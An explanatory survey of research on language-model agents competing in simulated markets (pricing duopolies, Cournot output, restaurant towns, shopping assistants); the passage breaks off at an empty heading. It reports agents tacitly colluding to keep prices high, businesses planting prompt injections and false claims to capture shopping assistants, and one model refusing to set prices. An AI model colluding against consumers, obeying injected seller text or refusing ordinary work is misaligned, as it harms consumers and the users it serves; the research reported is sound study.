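# How language-model agents compete, and how their competition differs from that of humans

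## What counts as competition between language-model agents, and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it is given. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a goal, information about its situation and a set of actions, then lets it act repeatedly without a person choosing each step. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more widely, as any autonomous systems that perceive their surroundings and act towards goals, but here the word refers only to systems in which a language model makes the decisions. Since late 2023, economists and computer scientists have had such agents run rival firms, bid in auctions, trade, and play games against one another and sometimes against people. Nearly all of this has happened in simulation, though businesses have started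 to let similar software set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

Two agents compete when both pursue something limited and one gains it at the other's expense. This may be customers (a simulated restaurant that wins a diner takes her from a rival), profit, a prize, or a shared stock that runs down as agents draw on it. The definition doesn't depend on motive, and in many experiments the agents are not told to beat each other. Each is told to earn as much as it can, and they compete because they are after the same customers.

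### One turn of a pricing experiment

Fish and colleagues designed a pricing experiment that several later studies adapt. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate agent sets each firm's price. At the start of each round, the researchers' software sends each agent a text prompt. The prompt states the goal, which is to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and gives the cost of making a unit and a price above which no customer would buy. It also includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the model wrote in the previous round. Finally, it contains a market record of up to 100 past rounds, with the agent's own price, quantity and profit and the competitor's price.

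In an example prompt for round two, a unit costs $1 and the ceiling is $4.51. The plans file includes the idea of starting a little above cost, at about $1.50, to attract customers and gather data. The record has one entry: own price $1.50, competitor's price $2.76, 87.58 units sold, profit $43.79. The model then fills in its observations, new plans, new insights and a price. Only the price directly affects the market. After both agents have set their prices, the software calculates how much each firm sells, adds a line to each agent's record and sends the next prompt.

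The model retains nothing between rounds, so the agent's memory consists of the market record and whatever it wrote in the two files, where each new version overwrites the old one. The agent never sees the formula that turns prices into sales, cannot message its rival, and has no information that the rival is a program. The information it receives is still enough to show that undercutting is profitable. In a second example, the agent earned $52.90 in round 4 by charging $1.75 while its rival charged $2.50. By round 9, both firms were charging $1.80 and each earned $32.66.

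Later experiments changed these details in ways that matter for any comparison. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four firms in the market, cut the record to 20 rounds and limited the plan and the insight to 40 words each. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gave its agents the profit formula, so they could calculate a good strategy before the first round. Agents without the formula have to find one by trial, as would a person who knew only past prices and sales. The study also kept each agent in an isolated session, and a coordinating program collected every move before revealing the results, so no agent could react to a rival's move within the round.

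### When rivals can gain together

Go is a zero-sum game, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. Most markets are not zero-sum. Two shops compete for the same customers, yet both earn more if both charge more, because the customers pay the difference. An agent in a market can therefore do well by competing hard with its rival or by holding back, and a high profit alone does not show which it did.

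Economists have two standard models of such rivalry. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the total quantity sets the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) lists crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity as markets where researchers have found similar competition. In Bertrand competition, firms choose prices and customers respond, as in the experiment of Fish and colleagues. Both models have a benchmark called a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

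A small Cournot duopoly (a market with two firms) makes this concrete. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to produce. If the firms produce q1 and q2, the first firm's profit is

(90 − q1 − q2) × q1

which is largest when q1 = (90 − q2) / 2. That is the firm's best reply to its rival. Both firms are on their best reply at the same time only when each produces 30. The price is then 40 and each earns 900. Neither can improve on this alone: against a rival producing 30, an output of 29 or 31 brings 899.

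If the two firms act as a single monopolist, they produce 45 in total, or 22.5 each. The price rises to 55, and each firm earns 1,012.50. Together the firms earn 225 more than at the Nash equilibrium. The gap between what their customers are willing to pay and what they actually pay shrinks by 787.50 in total.

Each firm has a reason to break this arrangement. If one firm keeps to 22.5, the other's best reply is 33.75. The price then falls to 43.75, and the deviating firm earns about 1,139 while its rival's profit drops to about 759. The monopoly split is therefore not a Nash equilibrium in a single round. When the game is repeated, the deviating firm still gains about 127 once. But if its rival responds by producing 30 from then on, the deviating firm earns 112.50 less in every later round than if it had kept to 22.5, and after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained. Firms that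 care enough about the future can sustain high prices through the threat of this response alone.

Firms that set prices have a stronger incentive to depart from the monopoly outcome than firms that set quantities. If their products were identical, they would undercut each other until price equaled cost and profit was zero. The language-model experiments weaken this incentive by making the products slightly different, so a firm that charges more than its rivals keeps some customers. Even so, in Lee's four-firm market, a single firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level of about 2.05 to 1.50 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's profit falls to 0.08. The firm gains 70 percent, compared with about 12 percent in the Cournot example.

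### Collusion, and a number for it

A price above the one-round Nash price is called supracompetitive. Collusion is one way for rivals to reach such prices. In explicit collusion, they keep prices high by agreeing to in messages. In tacit collusion, they do so by responding to each other, without communicating. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between side-channel communication and using only public market information. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, only tacit collusion is possible because the agents have no channel except their prices.

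To say how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly, most of these studies use an index from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who studied older pricing programs that learn by trial and error:

profit index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint monopoly. If both firms in the example produce 25, the price is 50 and each earns 1,000, so the index is 100 / 112.50, or about 0.89. Some studies, including *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), use prices instead of profits, and the two versions can give very different values.

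| Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Profit index | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 | 700 | −1.78 | −0.67 |
| 30 (Nash) | 40 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 22.5 (monopoly) | 55 | 1,012.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 80 | 700 | −1.78 | 2.67 |

The profit index can be equally negative when firms oversupply a market and when they price most customers out of it. Lee found that in markets of four GPT-5 nano agents, prices drifted above the monopoly level and the agents captured none of the monopoly gain. The profit index alone would have made this look like fierce competition, so Lee also reports a price index.

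The gap between the price index and the profit index is smaller in the results that Fish and colleagues obtained in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than the GPT-4 of their main experiment. The average price was 1.79, against a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit was 27.19, against 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price. They describe both averages as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, but the formulas give a price index of about 0.7 and a profit index of about 0.43. Two firms that both charged a steady 1.79 would have earned over 32 each, so some runs probably had unequal prices or prices well above the monopoly level.

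A high index does not necessarily establish collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) treats profits above the Nash level as achievable only through collusion, but Calvano and colleagues argue more convincingly that collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. They point to an earlier Cournot experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs with no memory of past moves restricted output even more than programs with memory did. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival's past moves, so the high prices may have come from a failure to learn. The response to a price cut is better evidence of collusion. The programs of Calvano and colleagues punished the cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to the old price.

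Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tried to rule out incompetence another way. They had language models, including GPT-4, play against a firm that always produced the Nash quantity and against a firm that kept adjusting its output to the best reply. The models chose well against both, but produced less than the Nash quantity when they faced each other. This makes incompetence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a rival whose output is fixed or soon settles is easier to learn against than another model that is also experimenting.

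### Comparing agents with people

The Nash equilibrium and the monopoly outcome are theoretical benchmarks that researchers can compute exactly for any market they invent, without recruiting human subjects. For a double auction, where many buyers and sellers post offers, the corresponding benchmark is the price at which supply equals demand. An agent's distance from these benchmarks does not measure how much it differs from people, who also deviate from the Nash equilibrium. Lee notes that laboratory experiments confirm the theoretical prediction that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, which suggests that human sellers collude to some extent when there are few of them. A pair of agents with an index of 0.5 might therefore be more, less, or equally collusive compared with a pair of people.

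Comparing agents with humans requires a human benchmark, meaning the recorded behaviour of human subjects in the same or a closely matched experiment. Such comparisons tend to fail because the experiments are not matched closely enough. Fish and colleagues added to one of their prompts a statement that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Impatience should weaken collusion because it makes threats about the future matter less, and they cite a 1993 laboratory study by Feinberg and Husted that documented this effect in people. The agents' average price hardly moved, at 1.685 with the new wording and 1.689 without it. But a sentence in a prompt is a different treatment from a payoff that actually shrinks with delay, and the two experiments also differ in other ways, so the results don't establish that people respond to discounting and models do not.

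People also differ in how they compete. According to Fish and colleagues, Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) found that managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting, got into more price wars and earned less. An agent could therefore look unusually collusive compared with one group of people but ordinary compared with managers who have high cognitive skills.

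Other models are a third possible basis for comparison. Lee gave the same market and the same prompt to the cheapest models of four companies, with reasoning off or at its minimum. In markets of identical agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the monopoly gain, DeepSeek's model 24 percent and GPT-5 nano none. This comparison cannot show how language models differ from people, but it does show that a result from a single model is weak evidence about language models in general. Repeating runs with the same model does not solve this problem. Lee repeated each market 20 times, but the repetitions differ only through randomness in the model's output, which is closer to questioning one person 20 times than to questioning 20 people.

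The choice of opponent matters as much as the choice of measure. In most of the experiments, models play against other models, and the natural human comparison is a market in which people play against people. If the rules match, comparing the two can show whether prices or profits differ, but it cannot easily show why, because both the agent and its rival differ from their human counterparts. A high price may be due as much to a lenient opponent as to the agent's own habits.

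Experiments that put models against people show who earns more from whom, and they can expose weaknesses that don't appear when models play only each other. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in their survey in which negotiating agents used classical bargaining techniques but were susceptible to hacks. Such experiments don't show how a person would have acted in the agent's place. To learn that, researchers also need to have people play against people, and they have to decide what to tell participants about their opponents, because people may bargain differently with a machine.

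The closest comparison of individual choices gives a model a role that a person once played, with the same instructions and payoffs and, where possible, the same moves by the opponent. This is meant to leave the player as the only difference, but a recorded opponent cannot respond to anything new the model does, the human usually played for money while the model is only told to value points, and the model may have trained on the published experiment. The findings also become outdated quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than human players in repeated games, while GPT-4 retaliated more strongly, and all three models are now several generations old.

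## Winning customers with products, reputation and advertising

The sellers in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment could attract customers only by charging less. Most shops also decide what to sell and how good to make it, advertise, and depend on what earlier customers have said about them. *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest experiments on how language-model agents compete, included all of these. It simulated a town with two restaurants and 50 customers, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 played every part. Each simulation lasted 15 days unless a restaurant gave up sooner. Customers decided alone in nine runs, and most of them ate in groups in the other six. There were few runs because each cost about $50 in model fees, or $90 with groups.

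### One day in the town

A restaurant agent starts with a fixed fund and must pay daily costs for its premises. At the start of each day, it receives a record of its recent income, expenses and customer numbers, along with diners' comments from the day before. It also sees the rival's menu, customer numbers and comments. The agent writes an analysis and a plan for the day, then carries out the plan through a restaurant-management program, where it can hire chefs, change the menu and write advertisements. At the end of the day, it writes a summary of what it did, which it sees when planning the following days.

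The customers then choose between the two restaurants after seeing each one's name, score, advertisements, menu and comments. Nobody in the town can cook, and everyone eats out once a day. The customers differ in income, taste and health. Katie, for example, is very poor and likes vegan dishes, while Chloe is diabetic and prefers Indian food. A customer who eats alone picks a restaurant and gives reasons. Families, couples, friends and colleagues first discuss where to go and then follow the majority.

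After a customer chooses a restaurant, the program sends the customer a quality score for each dish, and the customer uses those scores to write an account of the meal. Some customers also post a comment with a rating, and a group posts one joint comment. The restaurants read the comments before planning the next day, and other customers read them before choosing where to eat.

### Standing out and copying

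In all 15 runs, the restaurants tried to offer something their rival lacked, copied what worked for the rival, and added dishes to meet needs that customers had mentioned. In one run, the first restaurant began promoting local ingredients on day 2 and drew many customers over the next two days. The second used local ingredients in some of its dishes on day 4 and added a "Stars & Stripes Fusion Bowl" on day 5. The first restaurant replied with an "American Fusion Bowl". Comments from diners led to a vegan salad, a sugar-free berry parfait and a grilled seafood platter.

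These behaviours turned up in every run, but a run counted if a behaviour occurred even once, and 15 days leave plenty of time for one new dish and one borrowed idea. The average similarity between the two menus stayed near 36 percent throughout, which Zhao and colleagues explain as a balance between new dishes that made the menus more different and imitation that made them more alike. This may be right, but two restaurants that served the same cuisine and ignored each other could also have kept a steady similarity. Comparing menus from different runs, whose agents never saw each other's dishes, would show how much of the 36 percent came from competition.

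### How one restaurant took most of the customers

Zhao and colleagues counted a run as winner-take-all if, after the first five days, one restaurant held more than 80 percent of the customers until day 15. This happened in six of the nine runs with individual customers (66.7 percent) and one of the six runs with groups (16.7 percent).

They attribute the concentration to a feedback loop that begins with a small early lead. In the run they describe, most customers chose the first restaurant on day 1, partly because it was cheaper and had a more varied menu. Its customers liked the food and scored it 7.2 on average, against 6.0 for the second restaurant. On day 2, new customers saw the higher score and greater number of favourable comments and also chose the first restaurant. It then had more comments to learn from when it revised its menu. The second restaurant could improve its food, but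 it had few customers to notice the improvement and mention it in comments.

Groups weakened the loop, and Zhao and colleagues think this is because groups cared less about reputation and were more willing to try something new. They sorted the reasons customers gave for their choices:

| Reason for choosing | Individuals (%) | Groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Core needs, such as diet and taste | 37.0 | 27.6 |
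| Reputation | 29.4 | 10.7 |
| Signature dish | 18.1 | 22.4 |
| Wish to try something new | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| Loyalty after earlier visits | 4.6 | 16.9 |
| Affordable prices | 3.6 | 7.5 |

The table supports them only in part. Groups mentioned reputation much less often than individuals did, but they mentioned loyalty much more often, and loyalty also favours the restaurant that people already visit. Together the two reasons make up 34 percent of the individuals' answers and 28 percent of the groups', a much smaller gap than for reputation alone. Grouping also had effects unrelated to taste. Each group produced one comment where its members would have produced several, so a leader's reputation built up more slowly. With fewer separate decisions each day, the restaurants' shares probably also varied more by chance, and a single bad day could drop a leader below 80 percent.

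The difference between six in nine runs with individual customers and one in six with groups could be due to chance. If grouping had no effect, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that at most one of the seven winner-take-all runs involved groups. The evidence that individual customers concentrate on one restaurant is stronger, though the town made this easy. Its listed rules include no seat limits or travel, so a popular restaurant never turned anyone away and no diner had a reason to prefer a nearer one.

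*Market-Bench* (2026) later tested a market with more sellers, using 20 agents over six time steps. The agents bought stock within a budget, then competed on price and on the wording that made their products visible to buyers. A few sellers again took most of the market, but the cause must be at least partly different, since the simulation had no repeat customers and its buyers did not learn. Some sellers may simply have bought and advertised better than others. All the runs used the same market configuration, so it is hard to know how much the result depends on the number of sellers or the scarcity of stock.

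### Whether competition improved the food

Zhao and colleagues also concluded that competition improves quality. To judge this, one has to know how the program scored a dish:

s = 0.5 × c / p + 0.5 × f / 5000

Here c is what the dish costs to make, p is its selling price and f is the chef's salary. A dish that costs 6, sells for 12 and is made by a chef who earns 3,000 scores 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Raising the chef's salary to 4,000 increases the score to 0.65, while cutting the price to 10 instead increases it to 0.60. The formula has no term for the recipe, so a clever dish and an absurd one get the same score if their costs, prices and chefs' salaries are the same.

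Between day 1 and day 15 the average score rose by 0.26 at one restaurant and 0.22 at the other. These changes are large, since a restaurant that kept the same ratio of costs to prices would have to spend another 2,600 on salary to raise its score by 0.26. Zhao and colleagues also report that the average score rose at one or both restaurants in 13 of the 15 runs (86.67 percent). This adds little evidence of improvement, because at least one score would rise in about 11 of 15 runs even if each were as likely to fall as to rise.

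The restaurants came to spend more on each dish relative to its price, or more on their chefs, and at least one agent planned to pay more for the ingredients of popular dishes to improve their flavour. But every run had two restaurants, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase the rival caused. A restaurant without a rival would also have started with money to spend and might also have read comments asking for better food.

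Zhao and colleagues also have no direct comparison with people, because no person ran one of the restaurants. They instead judge the realism of their town by its agreement with theories from business and sociology that firms both differentiate themselves and imitate each other. Those theories don't predict how often a restaurateur with the same accounts and rival would do either. GPT-4 may also have been repeating what textbooks say, as Zhao and colleagues suspect. And because the same model wrote the menus and judged them, a restaurant agent's own tastes may have been an unusually good guide to its customers' tastes.

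### Model customers that buy for people

In the town, GPT-4 stood in for human diners, so any oddity in its tastes made the simulation less realistic. Such oddities matter for a different reason when people let agents shop for them, because sellers then have to win over the agent. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft studied such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*. Assistant agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor for customers, and other agents represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

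An assistant searches a directory, messages some of the businesses, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The customer's gain is the value of having the whole request met, minus the price. If the requested items cost $20 on average across the market, the experimenters set the value at $40. If the assistant then pays $18 for a complete order, the customer gains $22. If it pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses $18. The assistant therefore has good reason to ask questions and compare offers.

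Most assistants did little to compare proposals. When several arrived, assistants accepted the first 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, taking the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent among contractors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first every time in some conditions. A business's position in the directory mattered far less than the order of proposals. With three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, while Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last one listed 57.1 percent of the time among restaurants and 66.7 percent among contractors.

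Bansal and colleagues argue that a business in such a market gains more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. That depends on how much the offers differ, since taking the first offer hurts a buyer only when a better one is on the way. Their experiment on the number of search results provides some evidence that the habit hurts customers. When assistants received 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that more results led to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which made an assistant that accepts early proposals more likely to accept a poor one. They had also set GPT-5 to its minimal level of reasoning, which may have made its decline steeper.

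The experiment also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented 50,000 satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, planting text that looked like an instruction to the model, such as an order always to choose their restaurant. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although a strongly worded injection had some success with Gemini. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, businesses that used injections often received every payment, and the false awards and popularity claims also worked on the smaller models. Prompt injection has no close equivalent in advertising to people, although the best models of 2025 were already hard to deceive with it.

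A business that lied in this market faced no later consequences, because neither side learned from earlier transactions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) studies a market where sellers have reputations. Prices are fixed, and a seller can advertise high quality but deliver low quality, which the buyer discovers only after paying. Buyers see each seller's rating, and in one version they also see whether a product has a warranty, which gives the seller something to lose. A dishonest seller has to weigh the extra money from one sale against the customers it will lose because of a poor rating.

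### What sellers gain by appealing to a model

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured more exactly what makes a model choose a product. They showed shopping agents a mock web page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy one for a typical person. In each trial, they randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because the variation was random, any difference in how often agents bought a product with and without a given advantage is an effect of that advantage.

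Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice to the results, in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection by a fixed amount. For Claude Sonnet 4, the platform's endorsement tag, "Overall Pick", has a coefficient of 1.060, so it multiplies the odds by e^1.060, or about 2.9. If the agent buys a product 10 percent of the time without the tag, the odds are 1 to 9. The tag raises them to about 2.9 to 9, a probability of 24.3 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other changes. They report the results for the tags and the rating, and the remaining two rows follow from their coefficients.

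| Change to a product bought 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

With all three models, raising a product's rating by a tenth of a star helped its seller more than cutting the price by 10 percent. The agents sometimes missed small price advantages. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 bought a more expensive one about 9 percent of the time. Being in the top row helped a product with every model, but the best column varied. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Telling the agents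 to ignore position made little difference. Products at the top of the list still had an advantage when the agents received them as plain text, so the page layout was not responsible.

Sellers can use agents to exploit these preferences. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the sales figures of all eight products and asked it to rewrite the description of one without inventing features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But the change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of product category and buyer. In one of the other six, a phone cover gained 23.6 points. Only one seller rewrote its description at a time. If all eight did, their changes in share would average zero, because shares add up to 100 percent.

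Demand can also concentrate without a feedback loop. Customers in the restaurant town followed one another's comments, but buyers in the mock shop don't know what others bought, and the agents still ignored some brands of stapler entirely. If one model shops for a million people who haven't stated a preference, it applies much the same taste to all of their purchases. Allouah and colleagues stress in a later version of the paper that this concentration is also unstable. Even a minor update can shift it. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller can therefore lose its customers even when its rivals have done nothing. The main effects persist in newer models. In a poster on the same project that names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues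 again report that platform endorsements raise the chance of a purchase, that sponsored tags lower it, and that position effects differ from model to model.

### How human shoppers compare

People also buy more of the products that appear at the top of a page or that a platform endorses. Allouah and colleagues cite field studies of both effects, and they find that the models' sensitivity to price is broadly in line with estimates for human shoppers. But they tested no human subjects themselves, and they warn that their design doesn't match those of the human studies. Since the three models differ so much from one another, most of them must also differ from people in how strongly they respond.

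In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of similar products and asked which product in each pair was better. In some trials they added a line under one product's title, saying, for example, that it was a best seller or an expert's top choice. The added lines shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points, a lower price by 9.4, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. The largest shift among the models was more than 90 points, and the models' shifts were often three to ten times as large as the people's.

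Cherep and colleagues describe this as a strong bias in the agents, but a large response to price or rating does not prove poor judgement. If two products are nearly alike and the user has stated no preference, always buying the cheaper one is sensible, and it produces an effect of 100 points. A large response to the order of the products is a real fault, because order is unrelated to quality. Part of the gap between agents and people also comes from averaging. Among thirty people, a shopper who looks for bargains partly cancels out one who distrusts anything cheap. Repeated runs of one model are more like one person's choices, so it would be fairer to compare them with each person's own 50 choices.

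*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers, and the models looked less biased than the people. The agents inspected more listings, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a product by less. However, they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a weakness the people did not have. These findings can be reconciled with the other results. Reading one more listing takes an agent almost no effort, whereas a person gets tired or bored. In Bansal and colleagues' market, the assistants had to hold a conversation to learn more about a business, and most models contacted only a few.

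Wadi and Ma varied how much the models reasoned before acting, and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the models reasoned little. In every model that put the middle listings at a disadvantage, more reasoning reduced that disadvantage. A seller deciding what to pay for the top of the page would therefore need to know which model its customers use and how much reasoning they have paid for.

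## Setting prices and quantities without talking to rivals

The restaurants and online sellers could compete through quality, reputation and wording. In simpler experiments, each agent chooses little more than a price or a quantity and cannot message its rivals. The agents therefore cannot fix prices openly, which some models do when they can talk to each other.

High prices can still last, as in the Cournot example, if each firm expects its rival to respond to a price cut by lowering its own price. In the duopoly of Fish and colleagues, two firms that both charge the monopoly price of about 1.92 earn 33.75 each per round. The demand formula implies that one firm could cut its price to about 1.66 and earn 41.2 while its rival stayed at 1.92. If both then charged the Nash price of 1.47, each would earn 22.29 per round. The cut gains the firm about 7.4 once and loses it about 11.5 in each later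 round of low prices. A firm that expects even one such round does better not to cut if it values profit in the next round at least 65 percent as much as profit in this one.

An agent that has never seen the demand formula can't do this calculation, but it can cut its price, see in the next prompt that its rival also cut and profits fell, and write itself a note against cutting again. High prices could last this way without any agreement. They could also last because the agents never looked for a better price, or because they all started with high prices and stopped changing them.

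### Two prompts and two price levels

Fish and colleagues first ran five models as monopolists, because they wanted a model that could at least price well without competitors. Only the June 2023 version of GPT-4 settled at the monopoly price, which it did in all three of its runs. It earned at least 99 percent of the maximum possible profit in 96 percent of the last 200 rounds. Claude 2.1 refused to set prices in two of its three runs.

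They then ran 42 duopolies with GPT-4, 21 with each of two prompts. Both prompts make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore many strategies. One adds that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability. The other suggests "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and says that a price below the competitor's will typically sell more. Neither prompt mentions collusion or retaliation.

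With the aggressive prompt, price averaged 1.689 and profit averaged 28.6 over the last 50 rounds, giving a price index of about 0.49 and a profit index of about 0.55. The profit-focused prompt led to much higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly level, and profits close to the monopoly maximum.

The prompts differ in several phrases, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. Fish and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the aggressive prompt gave the agent information about demand that it otherwise lacked. They asked new agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically increases sales, and all 20 answers for each prompt were yes. But a fact that a model can state when asked may still influence its price less than one that the prompt repeats every round.

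Prices stayed above the Nash level when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. They also stayed above it when one agent had the profit-focused prompt and the other had the aggressive one. In those mixed markets, the profit-focused agent charged more and earned less than its rival. The 2026 rerun with GPT-5.2 used the profit-focused prompt and produced a profit index of about 0.43, well short of GPT-4's near-monopoly profits.

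*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) removed the product differences that let a more expensive firm keep some customers, so the cheapest seller got all the demand. A firm sharing the market at a high price could then almost double its sales by cutting its price by a cent, but agents built on Fish and colleagues' design still kept prices high. The study avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. This is sensible because a high price in this market shows only that the agents passed up an easy gain.

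### Plans about price wars

An agent might pass up the gain because it is concerned about starting a price war. Fish and colleagues looked for this concern in the plans that GPT-4 wrote from round to round. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war". Of those, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the profit-focused prompt.

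To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted runs partway through, which would be impossible with people. They restored a run to its state just before one of rounds 2 to 13, replaced the agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had the model choose a price again. Over 3,024 restarts, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. In 4,032 restarts with sentences in favour of undercutting instead, it was on average 0.038 lower. Both treatments erased the insights, so the erasure cannot explain why one raised the price and the other lowered it.

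This is good evidence that what the agent writes about price wars affects what it charges, at least for GPT-4. The effect is less than a tenth of the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices, although a small effect in every round could add up. Fish and colleagues call price-war concerns a contributing factor, and most of the high price remains unexplained.

They also estimated how agents responded to each other after round 100:

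own price = constant + a × own previous price + b × rival's previous price

A positive b means that an agent tends to set a lower price after its rival does, and a positive a means that this reaction fades over several rounds. With the profit-focused prompt, a was 0.484 and b was 0.103, compared with 0.280 and 0.022 with the aggressive prompt. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that was steeper where prices were higher.

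The estimated punishment is very mild, though. If both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, the larger estimates imply that the rival lowers its price by about one cent in the next round and by less in each round after that. Under the experiment's demand formula, the firm that cut its price gains about 2.8 and then loses about 1.1 in total, so the punishment would not deter a firm that could predict it. The estimate is an average over prices that the agents happened to set, and a large, deliberate cut might provoke a much stronger reply. But the regression alone is not enough to show that punishment kept prices up.

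### Restricting output and dividing up products

In the Cournot market of Deshpande and Jacobson, each firm chooses how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs. GPT-4's output and investment settled at or near their Nash values in all three runs against a firm that always made the Nash choices, and in all three against a firm that gave the best reply to the previous round.

In nine runs of 300 rounds, two GPT-4 agents competing against each other sometimes produced only half the Nash quantity. Over the last 50 rounds, average prices ranged from about 110 percent to over 180 percent of the Nash price, and prices at times exceeded 200 percent. Profits were generally above the Nash level, though the two agents did not always share the gain equally.

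Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents restricted output deliberately. They point out that investment stayed fairly close to the optimum in the same runs, so the agents could evidently optimise. But full investment was the best choice whatever the firm produced, so an agent could learn to invest the maximum every time, whereas the best output changes whenever the rival's output does.

They also simulated both firms switching to best replies, and found that output would reach the Nash level in about three rounds from any point in any run. But this shows where two firms that knew the profit formula would end up, and the language-model agents didn't know it, so GPT-4's good play against simple opponents remains the stronger evidence.

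In a market with five firms of unequal size, the four larger firms, which together held 95 percent of the market, produced less than their Nash quantities. The smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned over twice its Nash profit in some periods. Poor optimisation doesn't easily explain this difference, because the same model ran all five firms and didn't produce too little in every case. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the largest firm with a program that always gave the best reply, the price moved towards the Nash level, and replacing the two largest brought it almost to that level. They ran each of these markets only three times.

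Firms can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could both sell the same two products, and each had a cost advantage in one. According to Lee's summary, the firms did not communicate, but each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

Whether such a withdrawal is collusion depends on the costs. Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus the total quantity, and each firm makes one product at a unit cost of 10 and the other at 40. At the Nash equilibrium, the cheaper producer of each product sells 40 units and the other sells 10. The price is 50 and each firm earns a total profit of 1,700. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and sells 45 units, the price rises to 55 and each earns 2,025. Either firm could earn another 56.25 by returning to the rival's product, so it gives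 up profit by staying out.

If the higher cost were 55 or more, the high-cost firm would sell nothing even at the Nash equilibrium, so the firms would divide the products in the same way without colluding. A division of the market is therefore evidence of collusion only when the absent firm could have sold at a profit. Even then, its agent may have left after a few bad rounds and never tried again.

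### Markets where different models compete

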